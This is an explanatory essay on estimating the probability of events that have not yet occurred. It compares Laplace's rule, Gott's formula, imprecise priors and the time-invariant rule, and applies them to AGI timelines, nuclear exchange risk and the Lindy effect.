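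For the overall forecast, Davidson gave a starting weight of 30% to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights to reflect that AGI had not been built by 2020, as the engineers did with their two priors. This adjustment shifts weight toward models in which early AGI was less likely. For example, if first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight, their weights after 64 failures are 7%, 36% and 56%.

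| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

In Davidson's framework, decades of failure to build AGI cannot by itself bring the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, although people often argue from that failure that AGI must be far off. A lower figure requires a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. This conclusion does not depend on the exact figures used in the framework.

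### The forecast in 2026

These forecasts were made in 2021, and Davidson's central estimate was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Many people now expect it much sooner. By late 2026, some prominent AI researchers expected AGI within a few years, and even some who expected a longer wait thought it likely within about two decades.

The gap exists mainly because Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how good AI systems were and how fast they were improving. In 2021 this omission made the near-term figures too high, as Davidson acknowledged, because the systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowered the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The omission now makes the figures too low, because every year without AGI lowers them, including years in which AI systems come much closer to it. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year version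 will give a 2.6% chance of it in the following ten years. A starting probability from comparable cases is therefore most useful when there is no direct evidence of progress toward the event, and forecasters should revise it when such evidence appears.

### Objections and replies

The most basic complaint is that "first trial" has no clear meaning. A reader who commented on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the framework on the LessWrong forum, accepted that one might model AGI as a series of trials, but denied that there is a clear-cut first one or that we could learn about later ones from its probability. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, but Davidson's formula does not need a real first trial. Someone who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures has exactly the same beliefs as someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen none, provided that both use one virtual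 success. The first-trial probability specifies a distribution for how long the project will take, and a forecaster can set it by asking how likely success is within a century.

This reply leaves a problem with the distribution, which makes success most likely in the first year. Davidson also tried models in which several independent tasks must all be finished before AGI exists. In these models, the chance of success in a given year starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. When Davidson kept the chance of success within 100 years the same, requiring two tasks raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 tasks raised it to 6.9%. The change is modest because these models assume nothing about how many tasks remain. Knowing that several hard, unrelated tasks were still unfinished would lower the forecast sharply.

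Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the original version of that guide, notes that the framework depends very heavily on the first-trial probability, and that different reference classes would greatly change the conclusions. Davidson's reviewers suggested several others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. The ancient ambitions would give a much lower starting probability. Davidson argued for a higher one because an established field was working on AGI and most experts thought it feasible, which is not true of alchemy. This is a reason to prefer some classes to others, but it does not determine the starting probability. Davidson proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. Without such a test, there is little evidence that forecasts made this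 way are well calibrated.

A forecaster who uses comparable cases can also count the clean record twice. In the discussion of Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), Nuño Sempere asked how anyone knows that AGI is a highly ambitious goal. If the answer is that 65 years of research have not achieved it, a forecaster who lowers the starting probability for that reason and then updates on the 65 years counts them twice. Sempere added that the founders of the field were very optimistic and proposed to make a significant advance with ten people in one summer. Davidson replied that the goal would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, because AGI would allow the automation of nearly all labor, but conceded that hindsight might have influenced the range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, in which case it was too low. Anyone who chooses a prior after seeing the record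 runs the same risk.

Robin Hanson, one of the academics who reviewed the work before publication, began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by remarking that less than ideal mathematical papers scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to dig for them. Davidson's published version lists the inputs behind each estimate in tables and comes with an online tool for changing them.

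Another reviewer thought the central estimate was as reasonable as any other single number, but objected to using a single number because averaging many models into one probability hides how little confidence anyone should have in it. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half for heads, although a cautious person might bet on them differently. The reviewer would have kept a set of probabilities, each with its own weight, and chosen actions that limit regret across the set. Davidson answered that a single average is appropriate for someone who maximizes expected value, and that it made sense to start with the simplest analysis. He agreed that other decision rules deserved further work.

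## Fifth view: ignorance does not fix a number

After ten years without the event on the space station, forecasts for the next year from the second and third views ranged from 0.7% to 9.1%. On the fifth view, these forecasts differ because the record does not determine a probability, and a forecaster who knows nothing else should not give one.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, bases the case on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces a risk. Nobody knows where the ball will land, but there is good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because nobody has good grounds for any precise probability. Ignorance priors treat uncertain events as risks without giving grounds for the probabilities they assign. Weatherson objects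 that they turn ignorance into a guide to life, which violates the maxim "garbage in, garbage out".

A probability of one half is therefore a poor way to express having no idea. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) rejects the fifth view but gives a good example in its favor. You can be about 50% confident that the number of people born in 1984 was even, because you have equal reason to expect odd or even. But if a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, that evidence doesn't seem to settle whether the chance that the next item is toothpaste is 18%, 54% or 91%.

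### Two plays and a false certainty

Weatherson argued on Crooked Timber in 2007 that Gott's formula contradicts common sense when applied to two processes at once. The first premise is that the formula applies to any process when the observer knows only its age. Suppose play A has run for 100 weeks and play B for 10. The formula gives play B a 10/20 chance of still running ten weeks from now.

The next premise is that "both plays are running" is also a process. It began when play B opened, so it is also ten weeks old, and the formula gives it the same chance of one half. The last premise is the definition of conditional probability. The chance that A is running, given that B is, equals the chance that both are running divided by the chance that B is. One half divided by one half is 1, so if B is still running in ten weeks, A is certain to be running too. The result is the same for any two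 ages and any future date, as long as A is the older play. This is absurd, because an older play can close while a newer one keeps running.

Nobody disputes the definition, so a defender of Gott has to limit where the formula applies. A reader of the post suggested using it for each play but not for the pair. If the plays close independently, the chance that both are running in ten weeks is 10/20 × 100/110, or 45%, and the conditional chance is a sensible 91%. Weatherson replied that if knowing how the pair relates to its members counts as relevant information, the formula never applies, because every process belongs to some pair. If that knowledge does not count, the suggestion does not remove the absurd result.

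The dilemma is less of a problem for someone who has a reason to treat single plays as the basic units, for instance because producers decide about one show at a time. But that reason comes from knowing about theatres. The argument therefore shows that the formula fails as a rule for people who know nothing, though it can still model processes whose lifespans someone has reason to think follow Gott's prior.

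### The same test for Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule fails the same test. By November 2010, neither illness nor fire had forced an evacuation in ten years, so the rule gives each a 1/12 chance of doing so in the next year. Since there had been no evacuation for either cause in those ten years, the rule also gives a 1/12 chance of an evacuation for illness or fire. All three figures can be right only if the two kinds of evacuation always happen in the same year. With separate uniform priors and independent causes, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (11/12)², or about 16%.

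A forecaster therefore cannot sensibly give uniform priors to illness, fire and the combination all at once. Ignorance does not help in choosing which of them should have one, just as it does not help in deciding which outcomes to list.

The economist John Quiggin (2007) argues in the post *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* that when data are this scarce, even a little prior information has a large effect on the answer, so thinking about the problem is better than relying on the formula. A reader of the post quoted Steve Goodman's complaint that Gott's principle gives a 2/3 chance of heads after a single toss has landed heads. Laplace's rule gives the same figure, which might suit someone who knew nothing about coins, but anyone who asks the question knows more than that.

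### Norton on ignorance and equal probabilities

In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) argues that no probability distribution can express complete ignorance. One of his examples is a glass of wine and water in which the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. If equal ranges of that ratio are equally probable, the glass has a 2/3 chance of holding more water than wine. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and treating that ratio the same way makes that chance 1/3. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other, so there can be no reason to prefer either.

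Norton defends the principle of indifference against the usual conclusion that it is faulty. He considers it almost a platitude, since people with no reason to favor one possibility should believe each equally. He blames the assumption that degrees of belief must add up as probabilities do. He argues that a completely ignorant person gives every claim that could be true or false the same degree of belief, which Norton writes as I. "Illness", "fire" and "illness or fire" all get I, as do their denials. This value cannot be an ordinary probability. If it were one half, the probabilities of three mutually exclusive possibilities would add up to one and a half.

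Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, adds that a low probability can mean either that the evidence counts against something or that there is no evidence about it. Suppose a quantity has infinitely many possible values, and a forecaster who knows nothing about it arbitrarily gives one value probability 0.00095 and another 0.00005. If later evidence rules out all the other values, a forecaster using Bayes' rule becomes 95% sure of the first value, although no observation favored it over the second.

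A record without the event does little to distinguish between low rates. Ten years without it are almost equally probable whether the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so a forecaster who strongly favors one of those rates afterward must have strongly favored it beforehand.

Norton also reworks the inference from age. If all we know is that a process has lasted t years, we can rule out an end before then, but we have no reason to favor any later period over another. He accepts probabilities where facts support them, as with radioactive decay. If trials are independent and have a fixed chance p, the formula (1 − p)^n still holds, so his argument does not change the first view's upper limit and removes only what a prior adds. But his argument gives little help with learning or acting. Norton says no complete logic yet covers both neutral and unfavorable evidence.

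### Walley's imprecise model

Walley (1996) proposed a way to start from ignorance and still learn. In his example, someone is about to draw from a bag of colored marbles whose contents are unknown. The forecaster uses a set of priors instead of one and updates each by Bayes' rule.

For an event that either happens or does not, the set contains every beta prior worth s imaginary trials. The event may have occurred in any fraction t of them, so the priors are Beta(st, s(1 − t)) for all t between 0 and 1. After n trials without the event, each prior gives the next trial a chance of

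st/(n + s).

As t goes from 0 to 1, the estimate rises from 0 to s/(n + s). After ten years without the event, the upper end is 1/11 with s = 1 and 2/12 with s = 2. A larger s gives a wider, more cautious interval.

| Clean trials | Interval with s = 1 | Interval with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 10 | 0 to 9.1% | 0 to 16.7% |
| 25 | 0 to 3.8% | 0 to 7.4% |
| 100 | 0 to 0.99% | 0 to 1.96% |
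| 1,000 | 0 to 0.10% | 0 to 0.20% |

With s = 1, the upper end of the interval after ten years without an event equals Gott's forecast, and the Laplace, Jeffreys and Haldane forecasts all lie below it. The interval is wider for longer forecast periods. After the same ten years, the chance of at least one event in the next ten is between 0 and 50% with s = 1, and between 0 and 74% with s = 2.

Walley's model also passes the test that Laplace's rule failed, because its interval does not change when the list of outcomes is redrawn. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) shows that such redrawing can move Laplace's forecast anywhere between 0 and 1. Under Walley's model, evacuation for illness, for fire, and for either reason all get 0 to 9.1%. These figures are compatible because, within each prior, the chances for illness and fire add up to the chance for either, and the upper ends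 for illness and fire come from different priors. *Imprecise Probabilities*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the intervals alone omit some of the information in the set of priors.

Different priors can still give different answers after a long record. In an example from Bernard, the event has not occurred in 100 trials. With s = 1, the probability that its true chance is above 1 in 1,000 can still be anything from 0 to 90%, depending on the prior.

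### Whether a decision needs a single number

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have single probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for making choices based on a range of probabilities. Suppose someone's probability for rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%. Elga offers them two bets, one right after the other, and tells them about both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it stays dry. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees $5, so refusing both is a mistake.

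A person with a single probability never makes that mistake, because A is worth taking at any probability below 60% and B at any probability above 40%. With the range from 10% to 80%, however, either bet could have a positive or a negative expected value, and many of the rules that defenders have proposed allow a person to refuse both. The same problem arises with the interval from 0 to 9.1% if one bet wins $5 when the station goes the next year without an evacuation and loses $95 otherwise, and another wins $97 when there is an evacuation and loses $3 otherwise. Those rules allow refusing both bets, even though taking both guarantees $2.

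Elga considers three repairs and objects to each. People could bet according to the midpoint of the range, but evidence too vague to justify an exact probability should also be too vague to justify an exact price. The range could narrow after someone refuses bet A, but a refusal is not evidence about the weather. A rule could also forbid refusing both bets while allowing either refusal alone, but bet B pays the same whether or not someone has already refused A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

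Isaac Levi, a leading defender of imprecise probabilities, accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. A better reply is that the person, who knows about both bets beforehand, can compare whole plans. Taking both bets is better than refusing both at every probability in the range, so even a permissive rule rules out the plan of refusing both. This shows how a range can guide a policy chosen in advance, though it does not answer Elga's objection about someone who reconsiders at bet B. Bradley, who defends sets of probabilities and has applied them to climate decisions, concludes that deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

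Forecasting contests require a single number. A defender of ranges can enter one as a practical choice without believing it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For the interval from 0 to 9.1%, entering the midpoint worsens the expected Brier score by at most about 0.002 compared with the best number in the range. Entering zero is much riskier under a logarithmic score, because the penalty is unlimited if the event happens.

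Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, prefers a single probability together with a judgment of how easily it would change. Laplace's rule gives 1/12 after ten years without an event, and so does a beta distribution reflecting 100 events in 1,200 trials. One event on the next trial would raise the first figure to 15.4% but the second only to 8.4%. Lewis's approach records the difference in evidence while keeping a single number. It does not settle whether we must always be able to call one outcome more likely, less likely or exactly as likely as another, the question raised in *Should you go with your best guess?*.

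### The choice of s and the lower end of zero

Walley's model also requires a choice, the value of s. As s approaches zero, the model becomes as overconfident as Haldane's Beta(0, 0) prior. As s grows without limit, the interval stays at 0 to 100% however much data the forecaster collects. Bernard gives arguments for s = 1, which matches some standard confidence limits, and for s = 2 when there are many possible outcomes, but says the problem is not settled. Defenders can reply that the interval for a higher s contains the interval for a lower one, so raising s weakens the claim without contradicting it. But raising s from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the upper end of the interval, which matters to anyone who bases a decision on that figure.

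The lower end causes more trouble in practice because it stays at zero until the event happens. Until the station was evacuated in its 26th year, an agency could always cite that zero. After the evacuation, the interval with s = 1 became 3.7% to 7.4%. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, so it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%. With an interval from 0 to 9.1%, a permissive rule allows the agency either to buy the precaution or to do nothing.

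One answer is to choose the option with the best worst case, a rule that Elga attributes to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. The agency would then act as if the chance were 9.1% and buy the precaution. It would also have to spend as much to prevent every other equally costly mishap that is absent from a ten-year record, including impossible ones.

A stronger defense is that the zero results from a degree of ignorance that few forecasters have. Knowledge from outside the record can rule out the highest and lowest priors, leaving a set such as Davidson's first-trial probabilities for AGI, which run from 1/1,000 to 1/100. With one virtual success and 64 years of failure, these give a range of 0.09% to 0.61% for the following year. Davidson averaged over such models, whereas a defender of the fifth view would keep the range and accept that it may leave some decisions open.

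## Where the views part: what counts as a trial and when counting starts

A forecaster who uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one still has to measure how long the event has gone without occurring, which means deciding what counts as a trial and when to start counting. The record doesn't determine either choice. The length of a trial matters little once the record is long, but changing the start date can more than double a forecast.

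### Ten quiet years in decades, years and days

Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region whose seismograph has recorded no earthquake for ten years. Its architects want to know the chance of one in the next ten. The chief seismologist treats the decade as one trial without an earthquake, so Laplace's rule gives 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. An assistant treats it as ten yearly trials without an earthquake, which gives 10/21.

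If we divide the decade into N equal parts, the estimated chance of an earthquake in the next decade is N/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows.

| Length of a trial | Chance of an earthquake in the next ten years | Chance the rule gave the ten quiet years in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Decade | 33.3% | 1/2 |
| Year | 47.6% | 1/11 |
| Month | 49.8% | 1/121 |
| Day | 49.99% | 1/3,653 |

The last column shows why the forecasts differ. The two seismologists have the same record but very different priors, because one starts at 50% per decade and the other at 50% per day.

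The hidden prior has a simple form. If a trial lasts u years and the hazard rate is r, the chance of a clean trial is exp(−ur). Treating every value of that chance as equally likely gives the rate a prior density of u × exp(−ur), with a mean of 1/u. The chief seismologist therefore started by expecting 0.1 earthquakes a year and the assistant by expecting one a year. After T clean years, the density is proportional to exp(−(T + u)r), and the chance of t more clean years is

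(T + u)/(T + u + t).

Choosing a trial of u years thus has the same effect as adding u years without the event to the record. Ten extra years matter a great deal to a ten-year record, but one extra year hardly affects a record of 77 years. This holds when the trials are equal periods of time. Counting trials in other units, such as Davidson's researcher-years, can change a forecast however long the record is.

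The RAND Forecasting Initiative has a statistical bot that applies Laplace's rule with one day as the trial. It calculates a daily chance and keeps it fixed for the whole forecast period, although each further day without an event should lower it. After ten years without an event, this method gives a 63% chance of one in the next ten years, compared with 50% when the daily chance is updated. For a one-year forecast, the figures are 9.5% and 9.1%, so the shortcut makes little difference over short periods.

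### Deriving the time-invariant rule

Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on the unit by letting the length of a trial shrink to zero. With u = 0, the formula above becomes

T/(T + t),

which is the time-invariant rule. As u shrinks, the prior density u × exp(−ur) also becomes flatter, approaching an even prior over all positive rates. That is why the even prior in the third view gave the same formula.

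They had started with a different prior, which stays the same whatever the unit of time, as Jaynes required for lifespans. Let f(r) be the prior density. Changing the unit replaces r with c × r, where c is a constant, and turns the density into c × f(cr). This equals f(r) for every c only if f(r) is proportional to 1/r. After s events in T years, the posterior is Gamma(s, T), and the chance of no events in the next t years is (T/(T + t))^s.

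With no events, s is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance that the event never happens. Like Haldane's, the prior fails because the posterior density, proportional to exp(−rT)/r, has an infinite area near zero. Setting a lowest possible rate avoids the infinity but makes the forecast depend on the rate chosen. After ten years without an event, the chance of one in the next ten is 17% if the lowest rate is 1 in 1,000 a year, 6% if it is 1 in a million and 4% if it is 1 in a billion.

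A real occurrence would have solved the problem, because it would have multiplied the density by r and cancelled the 1/r. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success. The posterior becomes proportional to exp(−rT), as it is with an even prior on the rate, and the forecast is again T/(T + t). To treat all records alike, they recommend adding the virtual success even when the event has happened, which gives (T/(T + t))^(s + 1). They acknowledge that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, which is why the rule does badly early in a record.

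Sevilla and Erdil also reach the rule through Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favors hypotheses a short computer program can express. In their simplified version, each program predicts that the event will first happen after k steps, and its prior probability is roughly proportional to 1/k². Caves accepted Gott's formula under the same kind of prior. Sevilla and Erdil leave out the program in which the event never happens, because its share of the probability would keep growing with each step that passed without the event. Their derivation therefore doesn't support the rule for events that may be impossible.

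Nor does independence from the unit single out this rule. Any prior proportional to r^(a − 1), with a above zero, gives a forecast of

(T/(T + t))^a,

which depends only on the ratio of the future period to the past one. The time-invariant rule has a = 1. The Jeffreys prior for a rate is proportional to 1/√r, so a = 0.5, or half a virtual success. For a further period as long as the past one, it gives a 29% chance of an event instead of 50%. Changing the unit cannot settle which of these is better.

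In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk that a nuclear explosion would kill people in London. Nuño Sempere, one of its members, applied Laplace's rule to the 69 years since 1953 without a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, which put the yearly chance of one at 1/71. He then halved the figure because he thought the rule tends to overestimate. The Jeffreys prior would have given 0.5/70, almost the same as his halved figure. Using months instead of years would have changed his estimate by less than 2%.

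### The start date for a first nuclear exchange

The estimate still depends on T. A first nuclear exchange, in which two states use nuclear weapons against each other, could not happen while only the United States had them. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a statistical essay, counts from the first Soviet test in 1949. By the end of 2026, that makes 77 years without an exchange, so the time-invariant rule gives a 10/87, or 11%, chance of one in the next ten years. Another forecaster might count from 1998, when India and Pakistan both carried out nuclear tests. The record is then 28 years long, and the chance is 10/38, or 26%.

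| | Counting from 1949 | Counting from 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit on the yearly rate | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Next ten years, time-invariant rule | 11% | 26% |
| Next ten years, Jeffreys prior for the rate | 6% | 14% |
| Next ten years, first-trial probability of 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |

The start date also affects the upper limit, even though that method needs no prior. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* reports earlier estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war that range from 1 in a million to 7%. At 7% a year, the chance of no nuclear war would be 0.4% over 77 years and 13% over 28 years. Whether the record contradicts the 7% estimate therefore depends on when counting starts.

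The start date hardly matters when the first trial is given a low probability of success, as in Davidson's forecast of AGI. When he used Laplace's rule instead, the probability of AGI by 2036 ranged from 7% to 43% for start dates between 1800 and 2000.

Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters. It estimated a 1.1% yearly chance of nuclear war, or about 10% over ten years. That is close to the figure obtained by counting from 1949, but the two aren't independent because they partly use the same history.

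Using both start dates is also inconsistent. The best reason to count from 1998 is that an exchange between India and Pakistan became possible then, so 26% is a forecast for those two countries. But an exchange between them would also be an exchange between states, which the other calculation puts at only 11%, and a specific event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

One solution is to give each pair of rivals its own start date and divide the single virtual success among the pairs. Suppose only two pairs matter, the United States and Russia since 1949 and India and Pakistan since 1998, and each gets half. Their ten-year chances of an exchange are then 6% and 14%, and the chance of at least one exchange is 19%. These figures are consistent, but the equal split is an assumption, and adding more pairs would require further judgments about how to divide the virtual success.

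### Counting crises instead of years

Calendar years are a poor choice of trial if most of the danger comes in a few weeks. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, describes a path from peace to crisis, then conflict, then nuclear use. He cites President Kennedy's guess that the 1962 Cuban missile crisis carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, that crisis was about as dangerous as 40 years at 1% a year, but in a yearly count 1962 is a single trial like any other year.

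The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) lists six militarized crises between India and Pakistan since their 1998 nuclear tests, in 1999, 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. If each crisis counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/8 chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. At the past rate, there would be about two more crises in the next decade. The chance that both pass without an exchange is 7/8 × 8/9, or 7/9, so the chance of at least one exchange is about 22%.

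This is close to the 26% from counting years, because counting crises that come at a steady pace is much like counting time in longer units. The two methods give different answers when the future pace of crises differs from the past one. Four crises in the next decade would raise the chance to 36%. Counting crises also distinguishes the risk in a week of crisis from the risk in an ordinary week, which a yearly rate cannot do.

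One reader of Samotsvety's forecast objected that its estimate for the coming month looked like the figure for an average month, although war in Ukraine made that month far more dangerous. He compared this to using the yearly average to predict a flight delay during a winter storm. Another reader replied that a crisis can raise the estimate only so far. If a tenth of all months are as tense as this one, each can have at most ten times the average risk, because otherwise those months alone would account for more than the total risk. The first reader accepted the argument and lowered his estimate.

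Deciding which crises to count is harder. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) uses a data set of 52 pairs of states in nuclear crises. Treating each pair as a trial would give the next pair a 1/54 chance of a nuclear exchange. But a crisis among three states can supply several pairs, which are hardly independent.

Crises also differ in danger. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) classifies them by whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. The risk is lowest when neither side has that incentive and leaders can control escalation, as in the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam. It is highest when the incentive exists and leaders cannot control escalation, as in a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea. According to the article, the safest kind is likely to be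 relatively common in crisis data sets. A long list of crises without nuclear use may therefore provide little evidence about the risk in the most dangerous kind.

In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) studied five of the six crises between India and Pakistan and found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun preparing to use nuclear weapons in any of them. They prefer the term "crises in a nuclearized environment". By that standard, there may have been no real nuclear crisis between the two countries, and Laplace's rule would give the first one a 50% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. A strict definition leaves fewer trials, which raises the estimated risk of each, and little evidence about how often such trials occur.

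Martin Hellman estimates part of the risk of nuclear war from the early steps, which have happened. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, explain his calculation for a full-scale war between Russia and the United States that starts with a crisis like the one over Cuba. In his calculation, events that could start such a crisis occur 0.06 times a year, and a third of them lead to one. Hellman took a range of 10% to 50% for the chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use, and the same range for the chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying the four figures gives a probability of 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

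Most of that range comes from the two steps with no data. The other steps are uncertain too, because Hellman counted only three initiating events. Baum and colleagues point out that if history had gone slightly differently, there could have been one or five. They compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but experts disagree about whether any came close. Counting crises makes better use of the historical record, but estimating the chance of the final step still requires a prior.

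### Choosing a start date

Counting should start no earlier than when the event became possible. Years in which it could not happen are not trials, and adding enough of them would bring any forecast close to zero. For a nuclear exchange, this rules out 1945 and favors 1949. Someone could argue for starting a few years later, when both sides had more usable weapons, but starting in 1955 would raise the ten-year forecast by less than one percentage point.

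If reliable records begin after the danger does, counting should start with the records, because nobody knows whether the event occurred in the earlier years. Seismologists often face this problem when the last earthquake on a fault came before written history, and they usually assume a constant rate. *Time‐dependent renewal‐model probabilities when date of last earthquake is unknown* (2015) compares this assumption with models in which the hazard depends on the time since the last earthquake. With typical values, those models give probabilities more than 10% higher once the forecast covers over a fifth of the average interval between earthquakes, which is more than 40 years for a fault that ruptures every 200 years on average.

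The early years must also be comparable with the present. Davidson looks for a start date before which failures provide very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. By this standard, 1998 is a sensible start date for India and Pakistan but a poor one for the United States and Russia, whose earlier decades of confrontation are still some evidence about their present risk.

A forecaster who restarts the count at every important change soon gets absurd results. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor (nuclear-news, *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’*, 2026). Counting from then gives ten months without a nuclear exchange and a 92% chance of one within ten years. The end of the treaty may well have raised the risk, but the previous 77 years are still evidence. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule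 when the forecast period is much longer than the record. After a change of this kind, it is better to keep the old record but give it less weight.

Finally, the forecaster should choose the start date before calculating the result. Because the rule depends only on T and t, someone can get almost any answer by choosing T. Starting in 2016 gives a 50% chance of an exchange in the next ten years, and a forecaster who wants that figure can find an important event in 2016 to justify the date. Writing down the reason for a date first, and checking that the same reason would give sensible dates for other events, makes this harder. These steps do not guarantee a good choice, since most forecasters already know roughly how long the record is.

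By these criteria, 1949 is the better start date for a nuclear exchange between any two states. The 1998 date suits only the narrower question of an exchange between India and Pakistan.

### Averaging start dates or reporting a range

When several start dates remain reasonable, a forecaster can average over them. Davidson's central estimate for AGI initially put 85% of the weight on 1956 and 15% on 2000. Weighting the two nuclear forecasts, 11% and 26%, equally gives 19%. Updating the weights to account for the event's absence so far changes that average considerably.

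Suppose that in 1998 a forecaster gave equal weight to the two start dates, 1949 and 1998, and used Laplace's rule with yearly trials. The chance of no event in the next 28 years would be 50/78, or 64%, under the 1949 model, which already counted 49 years without one, and 1/29, or 3%, under the 1998 model. If no event occurred by the end of 2026, Bayes' rule would put 95% of the weight on the 1949 model, and the weighted average chance of an event in the next ten years would be 12%.

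This result is weaker evidence against the later date than it seems. The 1998 model did badly mainly because Laplace's rule gave its first year a 50% chance of an exchange. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the two models would have given 28 years without an exchange chances of 93% and 91%, and the weights would hardly have changed. Averaging the models can therefore give a start date little weight because of the prior used with it.

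Reporting a range of 11% to 26% shows the disagreement without requiring weights. But the true probability may lie outside the range, and anyone can widen it by adding another start date, so every date used should meet the criteria above. Baum and colleagues recommend trying different values to see how much the final answer changes. A forecaster can also check whether the decision changes. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the ten-year chance exceeds 5%, it is justified under both start dates, so there is no need to choose between them. If the threshold is 20%, it is justified under only one, and the forecaster should argue for one date or for explicit weights.

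### Periods that begin with an occurrence

Sometimes the only natural start date is an earlier occurrence. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. The list they use has three, starting with the Antonine Plague in the second century. If nobody knows when records became good enough to rule out earlier ones, counting has to start with that plague. The period is then certain to contain at least one pandemic, however rare pandemics are. The first one shows that such an event is possible but gives no information about the rate, so only the other two should count.

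The error can be large when there are few events. Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before their article was in September 2015, about seven years earlier. For the seven and a half years to the start of 2030, the time-invariant rule gives a 7.5/14.5, or 52%, chance of another. Counting the 2015 earthquake as an event within those first seven years would raise the chance to 77%.

The same question arises for the next use of a nuclear weapon in war. Baum and colleagues note that one nuclear war in 72 years suggests an annual rate of 1 in 72. They reject the figure partly because the Second World War was so different, with the weapons invented during the fighting and only one country possessing them. Whether the attacks on Japan should count also depends on why the period starts in 1945. If a forecaster starts in August because that was the last time anyone used the weapons, the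 attacks do not count, and the chance of another use in the next ten years is 11%. If the forecaster starts with the first nuclear test in July because that was when their use became possible, the attacks count, and the chance is 21%.

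## Does long survival predict longer survival? Tests of the Lindy effect

Under the time-invariant rule, 28 years without a nuclear exchange imply a 26% chance of one in the next ten years, and 77 years imply an 11% chance. The longer record gives the lower forecast because the rule assumes that the longer something has lasted, the more time it has left. This pattern, called the Lindy effect, holds for some things but not others. A book in print for 300 years will probably outlast one published three years ago, but a woman of 90 will probably not outlive a girl of nine. Researchers have measured the lifespans of companies, empires, products and much else, which lets them check whether age predicts survival in those cases.

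### From comedians to books

The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met at night to talk about show business. In "Lindy's Law", a 1964 article in *The New Republic*, Albert Goldman described their theory that a comedian has a fixed stock of material. Someone who appears on television every week soon uses it up, while someone who makes only occasional specials can last for decades. On this theory, more past exposure means a shorter remaining career, which is nearly the opposite of what the phrase means today.

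The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot gave the Lindy effect its present meaning in his 1982 book *The Fractal Geometry of Nature*. He proposed that a person's future output will, on average, equal their output so far. Nassim Taleb, in *Antifragile* (2012), extended the idea to everything without a natural limit on its lifespan, such as books and technologies. A book that has been in print for 40 years has an expected 40 years left in print, and if it is still in print ten years later, it has an expected 50 years left. Taleb contrasted such "nonperishable" things with perishable ones, such as people, whose expected remaining life shortens with each year.

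Ord finds that the boundary between perishable and non-perishable things does not match the data on animals and plants. In many species of insects, rodents, frogs and grasses, which produce many offspring and protect few of them, the death rate falls over much of the lifespan. A survivor's expected remaining life therefore grows with age for a while, even though these organisms are perishable. Humans differ because their death rate rises exponentially in later life.

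### When the mean or the median equals the age

The broad version of the Lindy effect is that expected remaining life grows with age, which is true of any group whose hazard rate keeps falling. The narrow version is that remaining life equals present age. This version depends on whether "remaining life" means the mean or the median, because the two cannot both equal present age.

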